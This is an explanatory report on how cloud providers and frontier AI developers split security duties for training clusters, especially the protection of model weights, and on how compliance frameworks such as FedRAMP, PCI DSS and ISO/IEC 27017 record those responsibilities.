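# Who secures what when frontier AI models are trained on rented cloud infrastructure

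## What is rented for a training run, and what a shared-responsibility model says

A shared-responsibility model is a cloud provider's statement of which security tasks it performs and which it leaves to the customer. Providers first wrote these statements for ordinary business computing, such as websites and company databases, but the statements now also apply to companies that train frontier AI models on rented computers. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models available when it is developed.

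The provider is the company that rents out the computers. It may be a large general cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, or a smaller firm that specialises in GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. The customer is the company that rents the computers, here usually an AI developer. Customers that share a provider's infrastructure are called tenants.

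Much of the security concern in this setting is about the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files that contain them can run the model. The theft cannot be undone, because the thief can make further copies and the developer has no way to find, change or delete them. Hadley (2026) makes the same point in *Guardrails Under Test* about models that developers publish on purpose, which nobody can recall once the files are available for download.

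A thief who has copied a model's weights needs little else to run it, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on the subject. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, or the arrangement of its parts, but might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. A thief can also remove the developer's safety training, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres (Thiergart, 2025).

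Weights are easier to defend because they are large and can be kept in one place. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can gather on a limited set of secured servers, with research ideas, which spread through code, documents and conversation. In May 2025, however, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. If a developer rents its computers, the secured servers that hold its weights belong to another company.

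### The layers of a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of servers that work together on one job. NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, publishes a reference design for such clusters called the DGX SuperPOD. Providers' clusters differ in the details, but the parts that NVIDIA (2025) lists are roughly what a customer rents.

The bottom layer consists of the building, its electricity and cooling, and the locks and guards that control who enters. The equipment inside stands in racks, and a single power shelf in one of NVIDIA's racks can deliver up to 33 kilowatts.

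The servers are flat trays that slide into the rack. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a tray with two modules, each joining two GPUs to one general-purpose processor (CPU). A full rack of a later version has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. The copy of NVIDIA's documentation on Manuals.plus lists four data disks of 3.84 terabytes in each tray, plus a smaller disk for the operating system. The data disks hold about 15 terabytes in total, probably enough for a complete set of weights.

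Every server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on its board that the customer may never notice. Administrators use it to manage the server remotely. They can switch the server on and off, watch its console and often replace its firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware before any operating system loads. The BMC keeps working even when the operating system has crashed. NVIDIA fits BMCs to its network switches too, and the parts list for the SuperPOD includes separate switches for an "out-of-band" management network, which lets administrators reach the machines without using the networks that carry the customer's data. Anyone who takes over a BMC may gain control of the server from beneath the operating system, where the customer's security software is unlikely to detect it.

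A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system. Providers often use DPUs to keep tenants apart. The card enforces the rules about which machines may exchange traffic, so a tenant who controls the server's operating system should not be able to change those rules. Supermicro, a server manufacturer, describes an eight-GPU server in which the DPU connects the machine to storage and the ordinary management network, while eight other cards carry traffic between GPUs.

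Training splits one model across many GPUs, which have to exchange partial results at every step, so the traffic between them needs its own network. Within a rack, NVIDIA's NVLink connections move up to 1,800 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Between racks, the SuperPOD uses a separate high-speed network that NVIDIA calls the compute fabric. Because the GPUs depend on each other, stopping one server for maintenance may force the whole job to stop and restart, which affects security work.

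Shared storage holds the training data and the checkpoints. Each checkpoint is another copy of the weights, saved with the optimiser's state (the running figures that the training procedure needs to resume). The job writes a checkpoint at intervals so that a crash loses hours of work rather than months.

The host operating system, usually a version of Linux, runs on the hardware with the drivers that let programs use the GPUs and network cards. A provider that rents out virtual machines also runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical server into several virtual ones, each with its own guest operating system. With bare metal, the customer rents a whole physical server, and the customer's operating system runs directly on it, with no hypervisor from the provider beneath it. In either case, administrators package the operating system and drivers into a node image and install the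 same image on every server in the cluster.

The training program normally runs inside a container, a software bundle that shares the operating system's core with everything else on the machine. The container runtime starts containers and keeps them apart from the host. The control plane creates, schedules and configures machines and jobs across the cluster. Kubernetes, an open-source container scheduler, is often part of it, and NVIDIA sells Mission Control for running the whole cluster. The training job is the top layer. It is the customer's own code, which reads data, updates the weights and writes checkpoints.

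Accounts and credentials (passwords, access keys, login tokens) do not belong to any single layer. Someone with an administrator's credentials for the control plane could start a machine, attach the storage and copy out a checkpoint without defeating any hardware protections. Microsoft similarly warns in *Describe the shared responsibility model* that an attacker who takes over someone's identity may reach a customer's cloud resources, however well the customer has secured the rest.

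### The AWS division

AWS published its first white paper on security processes in September 2008. *Amazon Pitches The Security Of Its Cloud* (Claburn, 2008) described it as an effort to build faith in the company's infrastructure, which had suffered a significant outage that summer. The fourth version of the paper added a discussion of "shared responsibility principles", according to *Updated*, a post by Barr on the AWS blog. By May 2012, Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, was telling customers at a company event that AWS was responsible for "the hypervisor down to the concrete of the data center" and that they were responsible for the rest.

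SiliconANGLE's report of that talk, *Amazon Web Services Security Chief Explains The Shared Responsibility of Public Cloud* (2012), comments on why the division mattered to AWS. In the reporter's view, the worst case for Schmidt's office was a customer who blamed AWS for the customer's own security practices. On that reading, the model was a way to allocate blame as well as work.

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, an undated web page, gives the current wording. AWS operates everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the physical security of the building, which it calls security "of" the cloud. The customer manages the guest operating system, the application software and the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies, which is security "in" the cloud. AWS's *Overview of Security Processes* (2016) used almost the same wording, so the division has barely changed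 in a decade. However, AWS takes over more of the stack when it sells a managed service than when it rents out a virtual machine.

NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* for GPU clouds divides responsibility among three parties. The cloud operator is responsible for everything from the orchestration software (part of the control plane) and the host operating system down to the building. The tenant is responsible for the applications it runs in containers, and the end user of those applications is responsible for user authentication and data security.

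Weights are the customer's responsibility in the AWS and Microsoft versions because they are customer data. In AWS's 2016 paper, customers decide who has access to their content and how they grant and revoke that access. Microsoft makes the customer responsible for data, identities, endpoints (laptops and other devices that connect to the cloud) and configuration choices under every type of service. A frontier developer is therefore responsible for protecting its weights, which it fears losing more than any other file, even while they are in memory and on disks that the provider owns and maintains.

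AWS applies the same division to controls. A control is a safeguard that somebody can operate and an auditor can test, such as a locked door or a procedure for installing updates. AWS recognises three kinds:

- An inherited control is one that the customer counts as met because the provider performs it. AWS's example is physical and environmental protection of the data centre.
- A shared control applies to both sides, but to different things. With patch management, AWS fixes flaws in its infrastructure and the customer patches its own guest operating system and applications.
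- A customer-specific control is the customer's alone. AWS's example is "zone security", where a customer may have to keep certain data within particular security environments. The label itself appears in an older copy of the AWS page but has dropped out of the current text.

The name "shared control" is somewhat misleading. AWS uses it to mean that two companies each do a separate job, in "completely separate contexts or perspectives", not that they do one job together or check each other's work. If a component fits neither side's description well, the label doesn't help in deciding who should look after it.

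### Four meanings of "responsibility"

Microsoft uses both "responsible" and "accountable" on its page without defining either, and ends by saying that customers never delegate accountability for their data. AWS uses "responsible" throughout its page. In ordinary use, the responsible party can be at least four things: the one given a task, the one able to do it, the one able to check that it was done, or the one who bears the loss if it was not. One company may fill all four roles, but in a rented cluster they are often split, as with a patch to the host operating system.

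Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the host operating system of a rented server that could let an attacker inside one virtual machine read another tenant's memory. Linux developers release a fix. Under the AWS model, AWS is clearly responsible for installing the fix on the host.

AWS is also the only party that can install the patch, since the customer has no login on the host. But some patches need a restart, which will interrupt a training job that spans thousands of GPUs if AWS cannot first move the customer's work elsewhere. AWS may then need the customer to agree on a time, and a customer in the middle of an expensive run has a reason to delay.

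Checking is harder because the customer cannot log in to the host to see which version it runs, or inspect the data centre. AWS told customers in 2016 that they could not visit its data centres or offices and would get reports from outside auditors instead. In a separate paper on risk and compliance, AWS wrote that it provides some of these documents only under a non-disclosure agreement. Such reports are evidence that a provider has a patching procedure and follows it, but much weaker evidence that a particular host had a particular fix at the time of an attack.

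The loss falls first on the customer, whose weights are gone and can't be restored by a settlement. Whether the customer can recover any money depends on its contract, not on the shared-responsibility model. AWS's 2016 paper states that it creates no warranties or contractual commitments, and that AWS's separate agreements with its customers control its liabilities.

For a patch to the guest operating system, the first three answers change. The customer has the task, can carry it out and can check the result. This time the provider cannot easily see whether anyone did the work, because, as AWS's risk and compliance paper says, customers do not communicate their use and configurations to AWS. The loss still falls first on the customer.

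RAND argues that the theft of future models could become a matter of national security, in which case part of the loss would fall on people other than the provider and the customer. Those people are not party to the contract and cannot check whether either company installed the patch.

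## Who secures each layer on bare metal, managed Kubernetes and fully managed services

The type of service the customer rents determines who installs patches and who does most of the other security work between the building and the training code. On bare metal, the customer runs its own operating system. With managed Kubernetes, the provider runs the software that schedules containers, and the customer supplies the containers. With a fully managed training service, the provider configures the machines and runs the customer's training job on them.

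Providers use these names loosely. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, runs its managed Kubernetes service on physical servers with no hypervisor, according to its security architecture page of July 2026, so its customers get bare-metal hardware without most of the work that usually comes with it. Lambda, a competitor, calls its managed Kubernetes service "fully-managed". In the table below, "bare metal" means the customer also manages the operating system.

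"Both" means the provider and the customer each have a task in that layer. "Implied" means the providers' documents don't name the layer, but a broader entry seems to cover it.

| Layer | Bare metal | Managed Kubernetes | Fully managed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Firmware | Both | Provider | Provider (implied) |
| GPU network | Both | Provider | Provider |
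| Host system | Customer | Both | Both |
| Drivers | Customer (implied) | Both | Both |
| Container runtime | Customer (implied) | Provider (implied) | Unclear |
| Control plane | Both | Provider | Provider |
| Accounts | Mostly customer | Both | Both |
| Storage contents | Customer | Customer | Mostly customer |
| Training code | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Weights | Customer (implied) | Customer | Customer (implied) |

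### Bare metal

Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) compares three levels of service. At the lowest level, the customer manages the firewall, patches the operating system and controls the users, keys and logs. Lambda protects the building and repairs broken hardware, but has no login on the cluster unless the customer grants one for a limited time.

Oracle divides the work at almost the same point. Under the May 2024 version of Oracle's *Security Overview*, a customer on a bare-metal server with no Oracle software owns "the entire software stack", meaning the operating system and everything above it. That would include the GPU drivers, the container runtime and the weights, although Oracle names none of them. A customer who rents a virtual machine still does most of this work. Verda, another GPU cloud, leaves customers to configure the operating system, network, firewall, access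 management and encryption of their GPU instances.

Customers are mostly responsible for managing and securing their accounts. Lambda sets up the first administrator login with a key that the customer supplies, and the customer adds or removes users after that. Oracle provides the system that checks identities and permissions, but the customer must protect its own credentials and is responsible for everything done under its account.

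The division is less clear below the operating system. Before handing over a cluster, Lambda installs the latest firmware it has validated on each server, including the BMC. According to its page on Lambda Private Cloud, its single-customer clusters, Lambda will help update the firmware of network devices if the customer asks, and will not touch them without approval. The page does not assign later server firmware updates to either side.

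With Bare Metal Instances, a newer product, Lambda operates both the BMC and the DPU throughout the rental. The customer gets direct access to the processors, memory, GPUs and disks, and to the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that can help prove which software a machine has loaded. Lambda writes that frontier labs choose bare metal partly for "direct firmware control", but customers of this product do not control the BMC.

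The provider and the customer both have to secure the control plane because each runs part of it. In the same product, Lambda's software creates the machines and attaches their storage, while the customer's software decides which training job runs where.

Both companies also share responsibility for securing the GPU network. Lambda builds it and installs keys that prevent the servers from changing its configuration. But every GPU server in the cluster has unrestricted access to the others over this network, so an intruder who takes over one may be able to attack the rest. The customer controls the operating systems and is responsible for limiting that damage.

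### Managed Kubernetes

CoreWeave divides responsibility by layer in *What CoreWeave manages*, an undated page of its technical documentation. The boundary is a "healthy, validated Node", where a node is one server in a Kubernetes cluster. CoreWeave tests each node before the customer receives it and continues to monitor it. CoreWeave is responsible for the building, network, hardware and control plane, and the customer is responsible for whatever it schedules on the node.

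The operating system and drivers are on CoreWeave's side of that boundary, but the customer makes some of the decisions about both. CoreWeave builds the node image and supplies the GPU drivers, while the customer chooses when to roll out a new image and which driver version each group of nodes uses. A security fix in a new image therefore doesn't reach a running node until the customer rolls out that image. CoreWeave updates the nodes itself only when a version reaches end of life.

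Responsibility for some components depends on who installed them, even when they all come from the cloud provider. CoreWeave maintains the software it installs in a cluster, and its automation reverses any changes the customer makes to that software. CoreWeave also publishes a package for Kueue, a program that queues jobs, and documents a safe configuration, but the customer installs Kueue and is then responsible for running it.

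CoreWeave is blunter than most providers about stored data, writing that it "doesn't organize, protect, or clean it up". This includes checkpoints. CoreWeave also tells customers to save checkpoints regularly, because it may take a faulty node out of service at any time. Regular checkpoints protect the training run, but they also give the customer more copies of the weights to guard.

Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) is Google's managed Kubernetes service. Google Cloud's *GKE shared responsibility* makes Google responsible for the hardware, firmware, operating system kernel, node operating system and control plane. CoreWeave's page doesn't list firmware, which presumably belongs under "server hardware". GKE customers are responsible for their containers, data and access rules. They must also replace the cluster's credentials periodically, keep their nodes enrolled in automatic upgrades, and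 upgrade manually if automatic upgrades are postponed.

Who handles GPU drivers on GKE depends on the mode the customer selects. In Autopilot mode, Google manages the nodes and installs a default driver, though the customer can request a different version, according to Google Cloud's *About GPUs in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE)*. In Standard mode, the customer sets up its own groups of GPU nodes.

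Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* also sets out a separate division of responsibility for AI work, with three layers: infrastructure, model and application. The model's owner is responsible for "model weight protection", so Google protects Gemini's weights and developers protect the weights of models they train. The page recommends that developers encrypt stored weights, restrict and log access to them, and sign them cryptographically so that tampering can be detected. The divisions of responsibility in Lambda's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's documents do not mention weights.

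The same page says that a customer who runs its own model is "responsible for security at every layer". That can't be literally true, because Google's general page makes Google responsible for the firmware and the control plane, which the customer can't patch. The phrase more plausibly means that the customer has some settings to choose in every layer. Someone who read only the AI page would therefore overestimate the customer's share. The general page doesn't mention weights specifically and covers them only as "data".

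Customers who use Lambda's managed Kubernetes service hand over patching along with the administrator rights needed to do it, a trade-off that the other documents do not emphasize. Lambda keeps "exclusive node management access", so customers can no longer log in to the nodes directly. Lambda says in the same document that it has no logical access to customers' data, but makes an exception for this service. Its administrator rights may extend to machines that hold the model weights.

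### Fully managed training services

SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's service for large training jobs, is only partly hidden from customers, who still see a cluster and can supply their own node image. AWS's general security page for the product family, *Configure security in Amazon SageMaker AI*, repeats the distinction between security "of" and "in" the cloud. It says that the customer's responsibility "is determined by the AWS service that you use", but does not divide responsibilities by layer.

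AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod AMI support policy* is more useful. An AMI, or Amazon Machine Image, serves as the node image. For the images that it supplies and still supports, AWS promises security patches for five components:

- the operating system kernel
- the NVIDIA GPU driver
- CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs
- a plug-in for NCCL, the library through which GPUs exchange data
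- the software for the Elastic Fabric Adapter, AWS's high-speed network card

A customer that builds its own image must patch "all components". A customer that keeps using an AWS image after support ends also becomes responsible for any resulting vulnerabilities. Responsibility for the kernel and driver can therefore pass from AWS to the customer without a change of service or machines. Frontier developers may well want custom images because they tune their software closely to the hardware. They would then take back much of the work the managed service was meant to remove.

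Google's Vertex AI exposes less of the underlying infrastructure to the customer. Google is now merging it into Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to a May 2026 Google Cloud notice. Under Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility*, as it stood in June 2026, Google secures the infrastructure and the platform. The customer controls access, secures its own applications, monitors them for security incidents and reports incidents to Google when necessary.

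Even on Google's fully managed service, the customer has one patching task. Google releases new versions of its prebuilt containers and virtual machine images when it learns of vulnerabilities, but the customer has to ensure that its jobs use them. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) describes platform services differently. It says the provider "secures and maintains" the hardware, operating system, networking and platform software, while the customer handles configuration, code, data and network rules. A developer that relied on this description could wrongly assume that Google updates the images in use.

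Some services leave the customer even less to do. Nscale, an AI cloud company, offers fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on the customer's data. The customer provides the data, job settings and access rules. Nscale runs the job, protects the base model's weights and handles "dataset storage & integrity", which CoreWeave leaves to its customers.

Nscale's matrix has no row for the fine-tuned weights, even though they are what the customer is paying for. The matrix also doesn't apply to a developer that rents Nscale's computers for its own training run. Nscale tells customers of its compute, networking and storage products to email its helpdesk to find out which security responsibilities are theirs.

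### What moves and what stays

Responsibility for the host system and drivers changes most across the three service types. On bare metal, the customer is responsible for both. On managed Kubernetes and fully managed services, the provider prepares the software and the customer usually decides when to install it. The customer probably keeps that decision because a new driver can slow or break a training job, and only the customer knows whether its job can tolerate the change. HyperPod can apply patch updates automatically, but only if that feature is switched on in the customer's settings.

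Responsibility for the control plane shifts further toward the provider, which patches and runs the scheduling software alone once the customer chooses managed Kubernetes. Responsibility for firmware and the GPU network also shifts toward the provider, though the documents describe both in less detail.

The provider is always responsible for securing the facility, but it may be renting the facility from another company. CoreWeave requires its data-centre suppliers to follow the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 security standards. Lambda reviews its data-centre suppliers' audit reports and allows the suppliers' staff into the building when they have a specific need. The guards may therefore work for a company that has no contract with the AI developer.

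The customer is responsible for securing training code and weights under every type of service, though a fine-tuning customer may supply only settings and write no training program. Where a document doesn't mention weights, the customer is still responsible for them as part of its data.

The developer remains responsible for its weights but has less control over the machines that hold them as the provider manages more layers. On bare metal, it can inspect the operating system, remove software it distrusts and decide who logs in. With a fully managed service, it has to rely on the provider for most of this. A fully managed service may still be safer for a developer with a small security team, since CoreWeave or Google can probably patch a kernel more reliably than a dozen researchers can. A large developer with experienced security engineers gives up more by using one.

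### CoreWeave's policy and its technical page

CoreWeave's terms of service include a second, shorter division of responsibilities. *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* makes the client responsible for anything within the client's "absolute control", including the software in its containers, its data and the guest operating system on any virtual server. CoreWeave is responsible for storage, compute and network infrastructure, and for the services and software it provides.

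The test works for the customer's own code, which CoreWeave has no reason to touch. It doesn't work well for the node image, which neither party fully controls. CoreWeave builds the image but doesn't fully control which version is running. The summary of the model on CoreWeave's security page puts "Operating System" and "Hardware Drivers" in CoreWeave's layer and doesn't mention the customer's part, but *What CoreWeave manages* gives the customer control over when the image is updated and which driver version it uses.

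Suppose CoreWeave releases an image that fixes a serious flaw, but a customer in the middle of a training run waits a month to install it. In the meantime, an intruder uses the flaw to copy a checkpoint. The security page's summary suggests that CoreWeave was responsible for the operating system, while the technical page suggests that the customer was responsible for the delay. *What CoreWeave manages* refers readers to the policy for the "formal division of responsibility", so the less detailed document might carry more weight in a dispute. A customer would be wise to settle the point in its contract.

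### NVIDIA's third party

Most of these documents divide responsibility for security between a provider and a customer, but NVIDIA's version for GPU clouds splits the customer's side between a tenant and an end user. Its description of the cloud operator's responsibilities closely resembles AWS's standard sentence but adds "orchestration systems", which makes the operator responsible for securing the scheduling software too.

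The three-party version suits a company that rents a cluster and sells a chatbot to other businesses, each with staff accounts and documents to protect. It suits a training run less well, because there may be no end users other than the developer's researchers. NVIDIA makes the end user responsible for the security of data "generated or used by the application". Taken literally, that would include the weights, since a training program generates them.

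This makes no practical difference if the tenant and the end user are the same company, but it could matter when one company trains a model for another. Under NVIDIA's wording, the company that commissioned the model might be responsible for weights on a cluster it cannot log in to. By contrast, when a company uses GKE to serve its model to several clients, Google gives that company extra duties, such as keeping the clients apart and encrypting each client's data with a separate key.

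### Shared and missing entries

The label "shared" is only informative when a provider describes each side's task. Crusoe, another GPU cloud, does this for most of the shared items in its managed Kubernetes service. For operating system patches, Crusoe supplies an updated image, and the customer applies it by replacing its nodes. For cluster logins, Crusoe generates a file of connection details, which the customer downloads and manages.

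Crusoe installs the NVIDIA GPU Operator, which manages GPU drivers on Kubernetes, and carries out critical upgrades. The customer may change settings such as the driver version, but if it "significantly" modifies Crusoe's configuration, it becomes responsible for the whole component. Crusoe doesn't define "significantly". Under its support terms, Crusoe will investigate driver problems that appear only with particular workloads, but it does not "own the outcome".

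At Lambda's middle service level, called co-managed, Lambda proposes firewall changes and the customer approves them. Lambda also helps with patching during agreed maintenance periods and logs its own actions. The customer can revoke Lambda's access at any time.

Other providers call a responsibility "shared" even when little of it is. Nebius' *Security you can rely on* lists encryption as shared because customers choose between encrypted storage and faster unencrypted storage. Nebius offers both options, but the customer alone decides whether to leave its checkpoints unencrypted for speed.

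Oracle's wording is vaguer. Oracle says it "shares responsibility" with the customer for making sure that the service, including its hypervisor, is well configured and secured. It doesn't specify which party does what, even though only Oracle can secure the hypervisor and only the customer knows which of its employees should have access to a training run.

The container runtime is the most serious omission, because a flaw in it could let a malicious program in one container take control of the server and read whatever is stored there. CoreWeave's security page lists "Container Support", which may include the runtime, among CoreWeave's responsibilities, but *What CoreWeave manages* has no row for it. Google's list of the components it patches on each GKE node doesn't include the runtime either, though Google warns that the document is not exhaustive. The runtime is also not among the five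 components that AWS promises to patch in HyperPod. AWS may well update it in new images anyway, but a customer would have to read the release notes to find out.

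## Responsibility matrices in regulation and standards

CoreWeave, Google and other providers publish their divisions of responsibility without a common format, which makes it hard for customers to compare them or notice what is missing. A formal responsibility matrix starts from a fixed list of controls, usually written by someone other than the provider. For each control, the matrix assigns responsibility to the provider, the customer or both, and describes the customer's part. Evidence that each side has done its part is usually in other documents, such as an auditor's report.

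The best-known responsibility matrices come from the US government, the payment-card industry, international standards bodies and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. A private company's training run normally falls outside the government and payment-card rules, and the other matrices are voluntary. But a provider that has filled in a matrix for a government agency has already answered many of the questions an AI developer would ask.

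### One control from the provider's package to the customer's plan

FedRAMP is the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. It takes its controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control IA-5 covers authenticators, meaning login credentials such as the keys administrators use to reach a training cluster.

The provider first describes the control in its system security plan, the main document in its application for certification. In FedRAMP's (2023) template for high-impact systems, the provider marks where each control originates. The options are more specific than AWS's three kinds of control. For example, "configured by customer" means the customer must change a setting, while "provided by customer" means the customer must supply its own hardware or software, such as a login system with two-factor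 authentication. The provider then explains how it implements the control and gives the job role of the person best able to answer questions about it.

Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider can mark a control as inherited from another company only if that company's service also has FedRAMP authorisation. Otherwise the provider is fully responsible for the control, even if the other company does the work. A GPU cloud that rents space in an unauthorised data centre would therefore be responsible for the site's physical security, including its locks and guards.

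The provider lists the customer's tasks in a customer responsibility matrix, an appendix to the security plan. An independent assessor tests the provider's part and confirms that customers can inherit the controls the provider offers.

Esri's *ArcGIS Online FedRAMP Moderate Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM) Worksheet* shows what the customer receives. Esri sells mapping software, and its worksheet splits IA-5 into lettered parts:

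- Under part (a), the customer creates and manages its own users and their authenticators.
- Parts (b) to (d) apply to customers that use identity federation, where staff log in through their own organisation's identity system. Those customers are responsible for the content, strength and management of the authenticators.
- Under part (e), the customer manages its authenticators and changes any default ones before deployment.

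Finally, the agency writes its own security plan. For IA-5, it would record Esri's part as inherited and describe its own part, such as who approves new accounts and how quickly it closes the accounts of people who leave. Matrices differ in how much guidance they provide for this step. Cloud.gov, a hosting platform run by the US government, says in *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021) that its spreadsheet includes guidance on which controls a customer can inherit fully and which only partly.

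The agency must also test its own part, because FedRAMP does not make the provider responsible for that testing. Esri's certification is therefore no evidence that any particular agency changed its default passwords.

### The end of FedRAMP's matrix

FedRAMP is retiring the customer responsibility matrix. It is replacing its current certification process, Rev5, with a redesigned one, FedRAMP 20x, and is changing Rev5 in the meantime to bring the two closer together. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)*, published in June 2026, replaces the matrix with a "Secure Configuration Guide". Under FedRAMP's *Recommended Secure Configuration*, which took effect only that March, similar guidance supplemented the matrix, and providers had to maintain both.

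Providers with an existing Rev5 certification will generally switch at their first independent assessment completed after January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and expects existing certifications to end no later than 2029. Customers will probably encounter both formats until then.

FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires a provider's guide to cover much less than a full responsibility matrix. The provider must explain how to securely access, configure, operate and close the top-level administrator accounts, and explain the security settings that only those accounts can change. The rules recommend similar explanations for other privileged accounts, but do not require the provider to name who is responsible for each control.

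FedRAMP says information about customer responsibilities belongs in the guide, and it plans to work with agencies on standard baselines that "clearly separate the responsibilities". Until those baselines exist, a provider could meet the guide's minimum requirements without stating who updates a server's baseboard management controller (BMC).

FedRAMP's case for the change is reasonable. It argues that its old templates took a lot of manual work to maintain and that providers tend to treat fixed requirements as a maximum. If a rule requires an action every 30 days, providers promise to do it every 30 days, even when their commercial service does it daily. This second argument is about the values FedRAMP set inside each control, not about who performs the control, so it supports loosening the templates more than dropping the list of assignees.

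The guide improves on the matrix in one respect, because FedRAMP recommends that providers let customers export their security settings and compare their administrator settings with the recommended defaults. A customer could then check whether a setting is safe, which a matrix can't show.

### What the two sides have to write down

PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard for protecting cardholder data, puts paperwork duties on both the customer and its outside provider. The requirements under 12.8 apply to the customer, and those under 12.9 apply to the provider.

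Under PCI DSS requirement 12.8, the customer keeps a list of its providers and the services each one supplies. PCI Security Standards Council's *How is an entity's PCI DSS compliance impacted by using third-party service* adds that the customer must investigate providers, have suitable agreements with them and monitor their compliance. The customer must also record which requirements each provider meets, which the customer meets and which they share.

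Under 12.9, the provider must acknowledge in writing that it is responsible for the security of the card data it handles for the customer, and must give the customer the information needed to record who does what. The Council narrowed this duty slightly in *PCI DSS v4.0 to v.4.0.1 Summary of Changes* (2024), so the provider must provide the documentation only if its service meets some of the customer's requirements or could affect the security of card data.

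The standard suggests, but does not require, a matrix for this record. For shared requirements, the record must show which company meets each sub-requirement. According to the copy of the standard published by WithPCI, this is because without a shared understanding each company will "inevitably" assume that the other is responsible, and the work may not get done. That mistake could easily happen with the container runtime, which several providers' documents leave out.

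ISO/IEC 27017, the international standard for cloud security controls, covers more kinds of data but is less demanding, since it is guidance and is mostly worded as what a company "should" do. The second edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out this summer, 11 years after the first. It gives customers and providers separate guidance, side by side, where their tasks differ. It also adds four cloud controls, including one on shared roles and responsibilities, to the 93 in the general security standard, ISO/IEC 27002.

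In the final draft, ISO advises customers to look for gaps between their security needs and what a service offers before they choose it. If the provider's controls are fixed, the customer may have to add its own. The provider should supply the information and technical support the customer needs. The provider's rules for running the service should also cover its staff's access to customer data and the sharing of information after a breach, both of which an AI developer would want in writing.

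In its commentary *ISO/IEC 27017* (2026), the consultancy IsecT complains that the new edition of the standard still treats cloud services as a relationship between one provider and one customer. The criticism is partly fair. The final draft does discuss supply chains, in which a company can be one cloud's customer and another customer's provider, and it has a control for agreements with "cloud service partners". But its side-by-side guidance has only two columns. A developer, a GPU cloud and the owner of the data centre would have to apply it separately to each of their two contracts, and nobody would necessarily compare the results.

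### Assignment and performance

A completed matrix shows which company is supposed to do a task, but not whether the company promised to do it or did it.

Under PCI DSS, neither a responsibility matrix nor an attestation of compliance (the document in which a provider declares that it meets the standard) counts as the written agreement that requirement 12.9 calls for, according to WithPCI. The customer therefore needs the assignment of responsibilities, the provider's written acceptance of it and evidence of the work. Using a compliant provider also does not make the customer compliant, according to WithPCI's *12.8.1 A list of all third-party service providers (TPSPs)*.

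The strength of the evidence varies considerably between schemes. FedRAMP has an independent assessor test the provider's part, while the agency tests its own. The Cloud Security Alliance expects the provider and the customer each to implement, operate and audit their own parts of its Cloud Controls Matrix, according to Plerion's *SSRM Control Implementation*. IsecT reports that ISO has no plans for a standard for certifying cloud providers specifically, although providers can be certified under the general standard, ISO/IEC 27001.

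As with AWS's audit reports, none of this shows what happened on a particular server, so a useful matrix should also state which logs or measurements each side will provide and how often.

### Standards that add the AI developer

The Cloud Controls Matrix divides work between a cloud provider and its customer. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance released an AI Controls Matrix, which contains all the cloud controls and adds others for AI. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) gives the current total as 247 controls in 18 domains. The Model Security domain has 13 controls and covers topics including "model weights protection".

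The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* lists five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. A model provider develops, trains and distributes models, and an orchestrated service provider offers platforms that connect models to a company's other systems. The cloud service provider delivers the underlying infrastructure and is responsible for controls in the services it sells, according to *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026).

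These names are easy to misread when applied to a training run. A developer that rents a cluster is a customer in its cloud contract but a "model provider" in the AI matrix. "AI customer" presumably means a company that uses a finished AI product, so the guidelines for AI customers would be the wrong ones for a developer's security team. Google trains models on its own cloud, so it has at least two of the roles.

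The matrix has a column for who owns each control, and the Alliance publishes separate implementation and auditing guidelines for each role, so it comes closest of these standards to what a developer needs. However, the evidence behind a provider's answers may be thin. At the first level of the Alliance's STAR for AI programme, a company assesses itself with a 320-question questionnaire. Only the second level involves an outside auditor.

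Bregkou also compares the AI matrix with other frameworks, and the results help explain why responsibility for weights is so often unclear. About a third of the matrix's controls have no counterpart in the EU's AI Act, which does not prescribe infrastructure security. AIUC-1, a framework for certifying the security of AI agents, lacks 104 of the controls, 97 of them by design because it relies on general standards such as ISO 27001 for matters like physical security. The Alliance made the comparison itself, and it naturally favours the Alliance's own product. Still, an AI framework that leaves infrastructure to general standards will not clarify responsibility for weights if those standards treat weights as ordinary data.

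NIST is adapting its general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, to AI by writing overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. In October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, following an executive order directing federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

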